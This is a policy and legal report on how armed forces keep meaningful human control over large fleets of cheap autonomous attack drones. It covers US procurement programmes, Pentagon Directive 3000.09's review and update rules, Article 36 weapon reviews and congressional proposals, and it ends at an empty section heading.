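# Meaningful human control over large fleets of expendable autonomous drones

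## What these drone fleets are and what human control over them means

Armed forces are buying small armed drones by the tens of thousands, often for a few thousand dollars each, and some of these drones carry software that can follow a target or choose one. Defence officials call these drones *attritable*, meaning cheap enough that a commander accepts losing them in use, though troops may recover any that survive. Many are one-way attack drones, which are destroyed when the warhead they carry explodes. *Meaningful human control* is the standard that people must have real and informed influence over each use of force. The term has been common in international debate since the 2010s.

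Suppose one officer launches several hundred drones whose software the manufacturer changed last week. The officer can't watch every drone, so to control what they attack, the officer would have to know beforehand how they behave and have some way of stopping them. Both get harder as the fleet grows and the software changes. Governments wrote their rules for approving and testing autonomous weapons with fewer and slower-changing systems in mind.

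### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator Initiative to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in the air and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and the speechwriter Aaron Sherman, traces the idea to China's military build-up and to a procurement system that could take one to two years to confirm a need and pick a product. Replicator's staff ran those steps at the same time and had a first batch of systems approved by December 2023. The meaning of "attritable" was still unsettled at the first meeting of senior leaders, where one service wanted a definition that would not clash with its other plans.

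The initiative cost about $1 billion over two years, and troops received the first systems in the spring of 2024. Hicks and Sherman write that it was still on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. Outsiders have little evidence to check that claim against, because the team had decided never to make some details public.

LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136, as Simkins reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first LUCAS squadron on 3 December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The command used the drones against Iran within three months. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that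 it had sent the command more than 25,000 systems that year, for about $782 million. But more than 24,000 of those were defences against drones, and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

The robotics company Machina has won a $9 million contract to show that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). If that works, a changed design could quickly go from a computer file to a launcher without passing through a factory at home.

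The largest purchases come from the Drone Dominance Program, a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Most are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's own camera. Military operators fly vendors' drones in Pentagon trials called Gauntlets, and the vendors with the best scores win orders.

Officials want to cut the price of a drone from $5,000 to about $3,000 as orders grow from 30,000 to 150,000 a round, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* from the War Department, the administration's current name for the Defense Department. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet* puts the first round's orders at about $150 million, or $5,000 per drone if the official count of 30,000 is correct. The Marine Corps has already paid less, spending $17 million on about 8,000 drones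 from the startup Neros, or roughly $2,125 each, by the figures in the same publication's *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

That count should be read with caution, because Breaking Defense (2026) found only 20,000 drones on the programme's own website in June 2026. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that by late August the site showed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered, some of which still awaited inspection. The Pentagon had wanted all of them within four and a half months of a contest that ended in March, but only three of the eleven companies had finished delivering. Roblin suspects that a shortage of parts from outside China caused the delay. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September the Pentagon nonetheless announced plans to buy about 60,000 more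 from the winners of a second round. Roblin estimates that Russia and Ukraine build many millions of such drones a year.

A first-person-view drone ordinarily needs a pilot's full attention, so most of these purchases do not yet let one person control hundreds of drones. That requires software that takes over the piloting, which vendors are selling. Anduril, an American defence company, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

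### Who picks the target

The Pentagon sorts these weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard view among states and scholars, and they point out that it includes landmines, which have no artificial intelligence. Among drones, the Russian V2U is a likely example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without a radio link.

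An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* picks its own targets but is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an operator "on the loop".

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One version of the Shrike, the drone that came top in the first Gauntlet, is semi-autonomous. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, its pilot marks a target up to a kilometre away, and a tracking camera then guides the drone to it, even if the enemy jams the control link.

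These labels depend on how a drone is configured and used, not on its airframe. The Altius can carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target, which makes it semi-autonomous when used that way. To move the same drone up a class, someone would only have to switch off the consent step in its software or, where the software already allows it to attack alone, order the operators to let it. The Pentagon's wording leaves some doubt about whether capability alone decides the class. The word "can" suggests that it does, but Just Security reads the line as depending on whether the weapon is "able and authorized" to choose. On that second reading, a commander's order is enough to change the class, which affects the approvals a weapon needs.

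The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks can also become unclear in flight. A *specific target group* is a discrete set of targets, such as one particular tank formation; a type of tank is too broad. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, the Pentagon's definition does not settle whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. The attack may have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous without any change to the software.

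It is not entirely clear how far up this scale the United States has gone. Just Security knows of no report that it has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

### Control, judgment or command

The phrase *meaningful human control* entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group. States began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva the next year, and many adopted the phrase before its meaning was settled. In a 2015 primer, the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a working definition. Under it, the operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, knows enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful, and is properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Horowitz later joined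 the Pentagon, where he helped assess whether its Replicator drone program was feasible.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known theory of meaningful human control in 2018. They argued that people can control a system without operating it directly if it meets two conditions, which they adapted from philosophical work on moral responsibility. The first is *tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A drone tracks its commander's reasons for sparing civilians if it breaks off its attack when a school bus pulls up beside the target, but not if it flies on and nobody can call it off. The second is *tracing*: the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that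 others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a separate decision for each drone, so an officer in charge of several hundred does not automatically fail them. Last week's software change is the bigger threat. It may have altered what the drones respond to, which affects tracking. The officer may also understand only the old version, in which case tracing fails unless someone else in the chain understands the new one in the setting where it will operate. The engineer who wrote the update may not know where the drones are going. The theory sets no threshold for how reliably a drone must respond to those reasons, or how well the responsible person must understand it.

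The US government prefers a different standard. Under Pentagon policy, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply *appropriate levels of human judgment* to decisions about using force. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the standard is deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. It also depends on the time available, the weapon's purpose and how the weapon might fail. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond and could lose the ship if someone had to approve every shot. A commander about to strike a truck in a town usually has more time and more to consider. On this view, someone can exercise judgment when authorising the weapon and setting its limits, and the operator need not be in constant control afterwards.

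That is a fair objection to any rule that fixes one degree of control for every weapon, but a weaker one to tracking and tracing, which do not fix a degree of control. The drawback of the American standard is that an outsider can hardly tell when a level of judgment was inappropriate unless somebody has written down beforehand what each situation requires. Diplomats have since moved towards a blend of the two, and the UN expert group on these weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

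In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "control". They argue that it assumes machines with little autonomy and a human who micromanages them, which limits what a force could do with more capable robots. They base their alternative on *mission command*, in which a commander states the intent, sets the acceptable risk and desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest.

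This probably describes more accurately what one person with several hundred drones would be doing. But mission command rests on trust, and in the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, trust depends on competence at the assigned task and goes with a shared understanding of the problem. Officers build trust and understanding by working with the same people over months. With a fleet that receives new software every few weeks, they would have to start again after each update. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Their objection that control constrains the robots also won't persuade people who want the robots constrained.

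### Numbers, speed of change and shared software

Under any of these standards, an officer who cannot watch every drone relies on what others learned about the drones beforehand. Engineers run *developmental tests* while building a system, and ordinary users then run *operational tests* in realistic conditions. *Verification* checks that the system meets its specification, and *validation* checks that the specification suits the purpose. A drone built to attack anything with a tank's heat signature could pass verification and still fail validation if its sensor cannot distinguish a tank from a bus with its engine running. After a software change, engineers repeat earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken (*regression testing*).

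Much of this work is done to prevent *unintended engagements*, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. *Fratricide* is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

The new fleets' size, rapid changes and shared software could strain this arrangement. Large numbers stretch the operator's attention and also bring out rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 flights would appear about 20 times if a force flew 200,000 drones once each. Operators in the second Gauntlet flew 1,858 sorties across 23 designs, by Harper's account, so they would probably have missed such a fault. Low prices help because testers can afford to use up far more drones than missiles, and an operator in doubt can ditch a $2,000 drone without much regret.

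The drones are changing quickly. Only 24 per cent of those in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres, but about six months later, all 11 designs that flew the long-distance trial reached 15. The winter's results are therefore a poor guide to the drones that will arrive from the autumn's orders. Software can change even faster, because a vendor can load a new version onto drones already in a unit's stores.

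Shared software can cause many drones to make the same mistake at once. A pilot who misreads a screen sends one drone astray, but if a new version of the targeting software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, every drone running it is liable to make that error on the same day. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Buying from ten or eleven companies limits the damage, as long as their drones run different code. But Replicator's second batch of purchases emphasized software that lets a mixed fleet work together, and a fault in that software could affect drones from several makers. Shared software does let a vendor repair every drone with one correction, provided someone has noticed the fault and the correction doesn't introduce another.

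## The Pentagon's approval rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule for approving autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. Officials may be working from an unpublished draft, but the 2023 text is the latest public version and apparently still in force.

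### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes mines, unarmed drones, cyber weapons, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. A plain first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers all the way to the target, arguably counts as hand-guided. If so, many of the drones the Pentagon is now buying fall outside the directive until a vendor adds software that follows the target by itself.

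An autonomous weapon needs *senior review*, in which three top officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs it too. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or massed attack, provided they engage only *materiel* (equipment, not people);
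- operator-supervised weapons that engage only materiel, in defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter a lot to large fleets. An interceptor escorting attack drones could choose and shoot down enemy drones without senior review, as long as an operator could stop it. The wording is also looser than for crewed ships and bases. A weapon protecting those must be intercepting an urgent or massed attack as part of local defence, while one protecting uncrewed craft only has to be "defending" them. An officer could argue that a drone that destroys an air-defence radar is defending the drones behind it. The drafters probably had in mind something closer to protection from direct attack, but the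 wording doesn't exclude the broader reading.

Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's normal purchasing process, with testing and a legal review, and officials are supposed to record why the exemption applies. The service developing the weapon makes the first decision on whether to submit it for senior review. A working group of policy, legal, engineering and testing officials can advise the service, but only if the service requests it.

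Commanders in the field need specific approval to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover. An order to let a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets would therefore need senior approval.

### What the officials check

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the approval before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the approval before fielding.

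*Formal development* starts once a design has passed an early engineering review. *Fielding* means making the weapon available for operational use, which includes giving troops prototypes to take to war. The process suits a missile that the Pentagon commissions and then builds over several years. It suits cheap drones less well, since a vendor may have finished one before any official sees it. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field, which suggests that a finished commercial drone could go straight to the second review.

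| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intends, or else to break off or consult an operator | No separate check |
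| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
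| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Two of the gaps in the right-hand column are surprising. Before fielding, officials don't have to check separately that the weapon stays within its limits or that it avoids hitting non-targets. Another part of the directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" about time and area, so the second review ought to catch a drone that strays outside its limits. That review covers bystanders only indirectly, through the legal review and tests for unintended engagements. The only explicit check on the risk to bystanders is at the first review, when the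 weapon may exist only as drawings.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these checks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but doesn't specify a level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out of a general policy, because the acceptable error rate, like the right level of human judgment, depends on the weapon and the situation. But someone then has to set a figure for each weapon, and the directive doesn't require officials to publish it.

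The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct the reviews. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to tell Congress. The waiver covers only senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

### When software changes

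A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon may need to pass both stages of senior review again. The directive requires this if the new version's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved one "so as to fall outside the scope" of the earlier approval. A drone approved for use against tanks in open desert might need a new review before it attacked trucks or flew over a city.

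A drone must go back to the three officials for review if it is modified, but not if only the enemy's tactics change, such as when the enemy starts using inflatable decoys. The service that owns the drone must watch for such changes and determine whether they call for more testing.

The retesting rules in Section 3 of the directive are broader than the rules for a new review. They also cover semi-autonomous weapons, and they apply to "any further changes" after a weapon's initial operational test, whether or not those changes are substantial. Testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, and they must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new *operating states*. An operating state is roughly what the system is doing at a given moment. For a drone, one state might be flying under a pilot's control and another might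 be homing in on a marked target.

Each new or revised state needs its own tests. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may have to repeat operational testing. Much of this is decided by the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office. The main retesting rule and the rule on new states both include the words "as directed by" that office, so the strength of the duty depends partly on how much testing the office orders. It also depends on what counts as a critical safety feature. A self-destruct timer plainly counts, but it is less clear whether the ability to tell a tank from a bus does, though that ability may matter more to people near the target.

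The directive requires testers to show, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly, so that they can correct a dangerous fault. The same ability lets a vendor send out an update every fortnight, and the directive sets no deadline for the senior officials to decide on one.

### A drone that learns to search

In a hypothetical case, the Army has fielded 2,000 one-way attack drones as semi-autonomous weapons, exempt from senior review. A pilot marks a tank on a screen, and the drone homes in on it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The vendor then offers an update. With the update, a drone that loses contact before its pilot has marked anything will search for any T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, and attack the first one it finds.

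The pilot in that case has not selected an individual target or a specific target group, which the directive defines to exclude "a particular model of tank or aircraft". The drone selects the target, so it is an autonomous weapon in that mode, even if pilots mark the target on nine out of ten flights.

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior review. A yes to any of its four questions sends the weapon to the ordinary purchasing process:

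- *Does an earlier senior review cover the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?* No. The drones have never had a senior review, and the new mode is autonomous.
- *Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends people's bases or craft against equipment?* No. The drone is attacking, and an operator who has lost radio contact can't stop it.
- *Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed craft against equipment?* No, for the same reasons.
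- *Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?* No. It carries a warhead.

So the update needs senior review, even if the vendor changed only a few hundred lines of code. The "substantially differ" test applies to weapons that have already passed a senior review, and these have not.

It is hard to say when a small software update needs the first approval, because the update may never have an engineering review that marks the start of formal development. The second approval, required before fielding, is easier to time. It should come before the vendor loads the update onto drones in a combat unit's stores, because the unit then has an autonomous weapon available for use.

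A developer could try to avoid the review by locking the search mode. The exemption depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If the code is on all 2,000 drones but the Army has forbidden its use, the Army could say it has no such intention. The directive doesn't settle whether that is enough for the exemption. It also doesn't require a physical lock, and another update might remove a software lock.

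Narrowing the search is the more defensible option. The directive counts some homing weapons as semi-autonomous even though they find their target after launch. The operator must have selected the target or group beforehand, and procedures must maximize the chance that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it switches on. For example, if a pilot sees six T-72s in a wood and a minute later sends a drone to search only that wood, the attack probably qualifies as semi-autonomous.

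But the position gets weaker over time. Suppose the tanks drive off across open ground at 30 kilometres an hour in unknown directions. After five minutes, each could be up to 2.5 kilometres away, within a circle of about 20 square kilometres. After twenty minutes, the circle covers about 314 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the time. A drone that searches the larger circle is much more likely to encounter a T-72 that the pilot never saw, and it may be unable to distinguish that tank from the ones the pilot did see. The directive sets no maximum area or delay. Just Security recommends that the revision address such cases by stating how tightly bounded a target group must be.

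### A fortnightly update

Suppose the three officials approve the search mode, and the Army fields it. Two weeks later the vendor retrains the drone's image recogniser, the part of the software that decides whether a shape is a T-72, on pictures from recent fighting. The drone's mission, operating area, target, expected countermeasures and operating states all stay the same. Section 3 still requires testers to check the safety features, but whether the drone must go back to the senior officials depends on whether its algorithms now "substantially differ".

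An engineer could argue in good faith that they don't, because the program has the same structure as before and only the numerical values it learned in training have changed. Another engineer could answer that those values determine what the drone attacks. Suppose the old recogniser mistook one bus in 1,000 for a T-72 tank, while the new one finds more real tanks but mistakes one bus in 200. The list of intended targets is the same, but a bus is now five times as likely to be mistaken for a tank. The directive provides no measure for deciding which engineer is right.

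Much would depend on how the officials worded their approval. If they approved "software that recognises T-72s", nearly any retrained version stays within its scope. If they approved software that misidentifies no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 on a stated set of test images, the new version is plainly outside it. The directive doesn't specify which kind of approval to write. Precise wording would make updates easier to judge but would also send more of them back for review, so officials in a hurry have a reason to keep it loose.

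The comparison is with the weapon that the officials approved, not with the previous version. If updates come every fortnight, twenty-six small changes in a year could add up to a substantial one, even if no single update looked important to the people who released it. To notice this, somebody would have to keep the approved version and test each new one against it, a duty the directive does not spell out.

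If the drones had stayed semi-autonomous, the vendor could have replaced the entire recogniser without triggering a senior review. The Army would have had to retest the drones, but the exemption does not limit how much the software may change as long as an operator still selects the target. That seems sensible when a pilot marks each tank on a clear picture, but it is harder to defend when the software proposes the targets and the pilot has two seconds to accept each one.

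### A restraint or a route to approval

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, thinks the directive restrains too little. The text gives that view a good deal of support. It does not ban any class of autonomous weapon outright, even those that select people as targets. Its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed meaning. One official can waive the senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

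Others see the directive as a clear route to approval that specifies which officials must sign, when they must sign and what they will want to see. That could make autonomous weapons easier to develop, since a company that believed the Pentagon had banned them would have no reason to invest. The Department of Defense presented the 2023 version as a demanding step on top of the testing and oversight that every weapon goes through.

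The two readings conflict less than they seem to. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That may be a fair guess about practice, but the text permits such a weapon once the officials have approved it. The directive is clear about who must approve a weapon but much less clear about what will satisfy them. If a fleet's software changes every fortnight, the developer also can't be sure when to seek approval again.

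### The dispute over the next version

In its June memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order to update the directive could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

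Yet parts of the memorandum would tighten control if the Pentagon took them literally. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is hunting for tanks without a radio link. The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a vendor from quietly sending a retrained recogniser to a unit in the field, though lawyers could argue over "materially" just as they could over "substantially". The yearly review of the directive itself would be too slow to help with individual updates.

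CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself. Its paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of the weapon as the drone, when the decision to strike increasingly happens in the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. For example, a program might pick 300 vehicles from surveillance video and send one drone to each. An official who looked at the drones one at a time might call them all semi-autonomous, because each simply goes where the program sends it. The present definition should already cover this case, because no operator selected the targets, but spelling it out would make it harder to overlook. CSIS also wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomy sooner.

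Members of Congress have argued about how much to leave to the Pentagon. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised the danger of friendly fire in a letter of questions. The 2023 directive has no separate rule on friendly fire, which it treats as one kind of unintended engagement. Somebody might want a separate rule because Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so a drone built to hunt that tank could recognise the model perfectly and still destroy a friendly one. That strike would count as a success in a test that measured only how well the drone recognised T-72s.

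Senators also tried to write limits into the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets military policy. A provision from Mark Kelly, also of Arizona, would keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of Kelly's proposal but based most of its text on a bill from two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

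The Senate text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but it would turn the senior review from a Pentagon policy into law, so that a future secretary could not abolish it alone. It would also specify more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. By Liang's account, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

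Some of these requirements would be hard for cheap drones to meet. An operator can't intervene once jamming has cut the link, so a strict reading of the Senate text might forbid the T-72 search mode. A looser reading might accept a timer that ends the search after ten minutes. Record-keeping is also difficult. A one-way drone destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the record before impact, but the search mode exists for times when it can't transmit. The bill also relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure that weapons work as expected, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

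The less detailed House version would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let the department decide most of them. The difference matters more now that the administration has become impatient with limits on military AI. Liang linked the senators' interest to unease over the administration's changes, which include a January 2026 order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

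Neither version appears to have become law. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*), and the House passed its own by 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 14 July, a Senate vote to clear the way for debate failed with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 votes needed. The latest step recorded in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is another motion to take up the bill, on 27 July. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only House documents.

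## Legal reviews and international rules for weapons that keep changing

American weapons must also pass a *legal review*, whatever Congress decides about senior review. In a legal review, lawyers check whether the armed forces could use a weapon lawfully. Most other countries must do the same under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions' rules on war. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

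About 175 states are party to the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined. American lawyers began reviewing weapons in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and Pentagon policy still requires them to review weapons that the armed forces plan to buy or modify. The Pentagon can drop that requirement by changing its own policy, whereas Britain would have to withdraw from the protocol.

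Many states with a duty to review weapons may do little to fulfil it. Article 36 doesn't specify who should carry out a review or how, and governments need not publish the results. Published counts have found only about 20 states with a standing procedure, though others may review weapons case by case or in secret. This matters for cheap drones because they are easy to export. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, advised in a 2006 guide that a buyer must reach its own conclusion and not simply rely on the seller's. A country with no reviewers or test range would have little evidence beyond the vendor's figures.

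### One review, step by step

Before its update, the drone that hunted T-72 tanks in the earlier example needed a pilot to mark each tank. Lawyers reviewing that version first establish what the weapon is and how troops will normally use it. They don't have to anticipate every misuse, since a soldier can aim any rifle at a civilian.

Next, the lawyers look for treaties that ban particular weapons, such as poison gas and blinding lasers. Another treaty bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments that X-rays can't detect. If the vendor prints its warhead casings in plastic, the lawyers would want to know whether the plastic or the metal mainly causes the injuries.

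The lawyers then apply two general prohibitions. The first covers weapons that cause *unnecessary suffering*, meaning injury beyond what the military purpose requires. An ordinary anti-tank warhead should pass that test. The second covers *indiscriminate* weapons, which troops can't direct at a specific military target or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. This second test is harder to apply to a drone that steers itself through the last kilometre.

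To judge it, the lawyers need data on how often the drone hits the marked tank, how far it misses by and how wide an area the blast covers. They also need to know how it performs under jamming, and whether its tracking camera can switch from the tank to a passing lorry. An average could mislead them, because a drone that rarely loses its target in the desert may often lose it among buildings.

The lawyers can approve the drone, reject it, ask for a design change or approve it with conditions. The conditions might forbid its use in towns or require it to destroy itself if it loses the marked tank. The ICRC's guide recommends writing these conditions into the instructions that troops follow. They are only as reliable as the data they are based on, so a new software version can make them obsolete.

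A weapon's legal review isn't very hard to pass. A drone that would be dangerous in a crowded street is not an indiscriminate weapon if troops can use it lawfully in open country. Lawyers have traditionally left it to the commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh the likely harm in each attack.

### When an update needs another review

The vendor's search mode, which lets a drone that has lost contact find a T-72 on its own, clearly needs a new legal review, because the ICRC's guide calls for one when a modification alters a weapon's function. It is less clear whether the fortnightly retraining of the image recogniser needs one, because the recogniser's function stays the same. The guide also covers any weapon that passed a review and was "subsequently modified", which would include a drone with a retrained recogniser. Read literally, though, that wording would also require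 a review for a correction to the battery display, and few legal offices could review every change that small.

A 2026 report on buying military AI by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as summarised by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, treats procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. Lawyers have some leverage at that stage, because a government can refuse to buy a drone until the vendor hands over its test data. But an update may arrive under an existing contract, with no new purchase to prompt a review.

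Weapons that keep learning in use are the extreme case, since their behaviour can change without an update. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons "almost certainly" could not go through the testing that armed forces need before fielding them. That is a good reason to freeze a drone's software between updates, but each update would still need checking.

The legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders have argued that reviews of autonomous weapons should focus on what the software does. If it performs a task that the law of targeting would otherwise impose on a soldier, such as telling a tank from a bus, lawyers should examine how well it does so. The review would therefore cover target-recognition software but not the battery display. Some scholars go further and propose continuous review, in which lawyers and testers follow the software throughout its life.

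States have discussed a similar trigger at the UN. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This is a better test than asking how much code has changed. Most lawyers would probably call the retrained recogniser's fivefold rise in misidentified buses significant, but they would learn of it only if somebody had already tested the new version on buses. Testing therefore has to come before the decision on whether to hold a review, and the draft does not specify that order.

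### How many drones, and where

A drone that has passed its legal review can still be unlawful to use in a fleet of 300. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and both depend on the size of the fleet and where it is used.

If one drone with the old recogniser meets one bus in the desert, the chance that it attacks the bus is one in 1,000. If 300 such drones search a town and each meets ten buses before it finds a tank, they will attack about three buses on average. With the retrained recogniser, they will attack about 15.

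The military advantage doesn't grow at the same rate. If the town holds ten tanks, the first 50 drones might destroy them all. The other 250 would still be searching, with the same chance of mistaking a bus for a tank. A review of one drone against one tank would not reveal this.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that it is rarely possible to tell from a system alone whether its use would be permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more. The law makes the commander, not the reviewer, responsible for weighing how many drones are used and where. But the commander can't do this without knowing the error rate in towns and how the drones behave together, and tests of a single drone may supply neither.

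Article 36 may already cover the release of many drones at once, because it applies to new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. Sending hundreds of drones to search a town together is arguably a new method, which would need its own review even if each drone had already passed one. Lawyers could then limit the number of drones in a given area, or require the remaining drones to stop searching once the known tanks are destroyed. The second condition assumes that the drones can still communicate.

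### Britain's policy on dependable AI

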